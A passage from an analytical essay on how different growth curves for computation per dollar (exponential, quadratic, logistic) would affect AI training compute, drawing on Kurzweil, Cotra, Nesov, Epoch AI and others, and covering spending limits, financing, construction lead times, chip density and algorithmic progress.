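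While training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, a switch to quadratic growth in computation per dollar would have little effect on training computation. If costs keep rising at that rate for five years and computation per dollar keeps its present pace, training computation rises about 3,900-fold. If computation per dollar instead starts growing quadratically now, training computation rises about 2,100-fold, a delay of five months.

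The world's total supply of AI computing depends more on hardware. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the same 1.49-fold gain in computation per dollar accounts for more than 40 percent of the growth.

### How earlier forecasts treated hardware

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that imitating a human brain would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He extrapolated computation per dollar and expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020.

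Epoch AI's figures show that $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought an average of about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second. The forecast was nearly 60 times higher. If the number of operations $1,000 buys grew 49 percent a year, it would reach the forecast level around 2036. With quadratic growth from the same starting rate, it would take until about 2058.

But companies didn't wait for the computing power of a brain to cost $1,000. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about 150,000 times Kurzweil's estimate for one brain. His price forecast was too optimistic, and it was also a poor guide to when anyone would have that much computing power.

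In her 2020 report on "biological anchors" for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra treated spending and hardware separately. She used comparisons with the brain, a human lifetime and evolution to estimate how much computation it might take to train an AI as transformative as the industrial revolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford that computation. Her median date was around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

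Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years and eventually level off. If the ceiling is high, the levelling-off barely changes a forecast for 2050. With a ceiling a million times above the 2020 level, for example, a logistic rises about 4,080-fold by 2050, compared with 4,096-fold for an exponential. A quadratic with the same initial level and growth rate rises only 27-fold. Assuming a distant ceiling therefore allows for almost none of the slowdown that quadratic growth would bring.

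Since then, both factors have grown faster than she assumed. The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently doubled every 1.7 years. She expected the cost of the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. That is growth of 1.4-fold a year, far below the 3.5-fold trend. Newer forecasts have the same structure. Epoch AI, for instance, predicts training computation from six inputs, including investment and hardware price-performance, and varies investment between its scenarios.

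### The wait for a thousand-fold gain

The choice of curve matters much more over longer periods or when spending is flat. Suppose computation per dollar now doubles every two years. If growth stays exponential, a thousand-fold gain takes just under ten doublings, or about 20 years.

A quadratic with the same starting growth rate has its origin 5.8 years in the past. It will have risen a thousand-fold when the time since that origin is √1000, or 31.6, times as long as it is today. That is about 182 years from the origin and 177 from today.

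| Gain in computation per dollar | Exponential | Fifth power of time | Quadratic | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6.6 years | 8.4 years | 12 years | 6.8 years |
| 100-fold | 13 years | 22 years | 52 years | never |
| 1,000-fold | 20 years | 43 years | 177 years | never |

The research model predicts that transistor counts will grow roughly as the fifth power of time if research effort stops growing. Compared with exponential growth, this doubles the wait for a thousand-fold gain, while quadratic growth makes it nine times as long. These waits are proportional to the initial doubling time. If that is 1.7 years, a thousand-fold gain takes 17 years with exponential growth and about 154 years with quadratic growth.

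With a ceiling at 2,000 times today's level instead of 100, the logistic reaches a thousand-fold gain in only 22 years.

Slower growth in computation could slow AI even more than the table suggests. One participant in the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post, notes that models improve only logarithmically with data and computation, so each equal improvement requires multiplying both by the same factor. If so, exponential growth in computation gives steady progress, but with quadratic growth, successive tenfold increases take 12, 39 and 125 years, each 3.2 times as long as the one before.

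### When spending stops multiplying

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) makes the best-known case that this will soon matter. It compares the computers that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a site in Abilene, Texas, planned for OpenAI in 2026. Total computing speed rises about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of such a system grows 2.35-fold a year, and at that rate would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion just about plausible, and $770 billion impossible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

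If spending then stops growing, training systems would get faster only through more computation per dollar, which Nesov assumes improves 1.4-fold a year. They would become about 2,000 times faster from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold gain would take until about 2050. Nesov also expects natural text to run out at around the same time, so the second gain would probably improve models less than the first.

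In the replies, Nesov accepts that spending would probably keep growing by about 10 percent a year over the long run, perhaps after a crash in the early 2030s. This moves the date from 2050 to about 2045. Applying different curves to Nesov's starting point shows that the same small change has a far larger effect under quadratic growth.

| Computation per dollar after 2028 | Wait for another 2,000-fold gain, flat spending | Wait if spending grows 10 percent a year |
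|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 23 years | 18 years |
| Fifth power of time | 53 years | 26 years |
| Quadratic | 260 years | 38 years |
| Logistic (ceiling 100) | never | 31 years |

Even slow exponential growth in spending eventually adds more computing power than quadratic growth in hardware does. In this example, it also means that computing reaches the target sooner if hardware follows the logistic curve than if it grows quadratically, because the logistic curve makes most of its gains early. Quadratic growth in hardware would therefore delay AI by centuries only if spending stayed flat for centuries.

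Spending has not levelled off yet. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Colossus 2 is already somewhat faster than the system Nesov expected for 2026. But Meta's Hyperion site should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, only about a quarter of what Nesov's trend requires for that year.

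Leading AI companies can also increase their computing power for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20 percent share becomes about 80 percent within five years.

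After that, their growth can't exceed the world economy's for long. Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world economy. Suppose it is $1 trillion in 2027 and new capacity has to quadruple every year. If computation per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, spending in 2030 would be about $19 trillion, or a sixth of today's world economy. With quadratic growth, it would be $25 trillion. Neither seems possible unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, so spending would reach its limit at nearly the same time on either curve.

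Lenders seem willing to finance AI computing for now. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since committed to the programme. Much of this lending was possible because Broadcom and Google, which profit from the project, agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. But investors also lent $4.5 billion without such a guarantee, at 8.5 percent interest.

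Revenue matters more in the long run, since Nesov's slowdown depends on AI not earning enough. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The total is approximate because the two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently. If their combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't expect this, and conclude that either growth will slow before then or AI will have reshaped the economy.

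Construction time could slow growth before a lack of money does. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning it and using it. Buying chips takes about six months, but building a new factory for advanced chips takes four to five years. With the added delay, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new capacity has slowed since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant.

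### Would hardware slow down as well?

Nesov forecasts that hardware will keep improving at its old rate after spending stops growing. A commenter objects that chip makers pay for research out of sales, so if sales level off, research budgets will too, and hardware progress could fall to nearly zero.

In Bloom and colleagues' model, constant research effort slows progress but does not stop it. Growth that starts at 40 percent a year would still be 22 percent after ten years, compared with 13 percent under quadratic growth. AI could offset part of this slowdown by speeding up chip research.

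Nesov replies that the 1.4-fold figure is an anchor for the discussion, not a confident prediction. The industry has also not yet seen the results of the money invested in AI chips since 2022, because manufacturing advances take many years. Another participant suggests that sales of phones and other devices could keep paying for research on smaller transistors.

One commenter estimates that computation per dollar will grow 1.4-fold a year through 2045. Computing speed per unit of chip area would grow 1.25-fold a year, and the chip area a dollar buys would grow 1.1-fold, partly because a shrinking Nvidia profit margin would give a one-time fourfold gain. Nesov answers that the margin is only about a quarter of a data centre's cost, so eliminating it would yield only a third more computation per dollar. The commenter's other estimates may hold, but the gain expected from the margin looks much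 too optimistic.

### Room for better chips and algorithms

Optimists about hardware point out that today's chips are far from any absolute limit. If manufacturers fit a billion transistors into each square millimetre of a layer, about four times the lower estimate for N2, and stacked 100 layers on a chip 30 millimetres square, the chip would hold 90 trillion transistors, nearly 270 times as many as Nvidia's Rubin. With layers 40 micrometres thick, each transistor would still take up the space of about two billion atoms.

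Such a chip would need a solution to the heat problem, and the industry's plans are less specific than the arithmetic. According to *Moore's Law, past and future*, IEEE's 2023 roadmap expects density to double once more around 2031, through stacking transistors in pairs, and expects no further shrinking after that. Further gains would have to come from adding more tiers.

Room for improvement is a good argument against a low ceiling, but it is little help in predicting how fast computing will improve. A 270-fold gain is well within the available room, and it would take 16 years if transistor counts double every two years or 89 years if they grow quadratically from the same starting rate.

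Better algorithms are a stronger reason to think slower hardware progress need not slow AI much. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models. If chips improved at their recent average rate, cheaper hardware explains only a 1.49-fold fall a year. The remaining 3.4- to 6.7-fold fall must come from other sources, such as better algorithms, smaller models and competition. If those sources kept their pace while hardware grew quadratically, a decade later prices would still be falling at least 3.8-fold a year.

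These prices are for running models, not for training the most capable ones, and algorithms may also have limits. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that computation, algorithms and data will all run into limits, so AI progress will follow a logistic curve and level off near the ability of a very intelligent human. It compares AI with sorting algorithms, where the largest gains came early, between 1956 and 1959. Commenters reply that much better algorithms are possible, because people learn from far less data than AI models do. One of them also expects an S-curve, but with a ceiling far above human ability.

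There is no sign of the levelling-off yet, and Alexander's examples are a reason not to expect it too early. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason.

Better algorithms can't fully replace better hardware, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A commenter on Nesov's post guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding computing power and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years. Under quadratic growth, a fixed budget would still buy more experiments every year, but the yearly percentage increase would keep shrinking.
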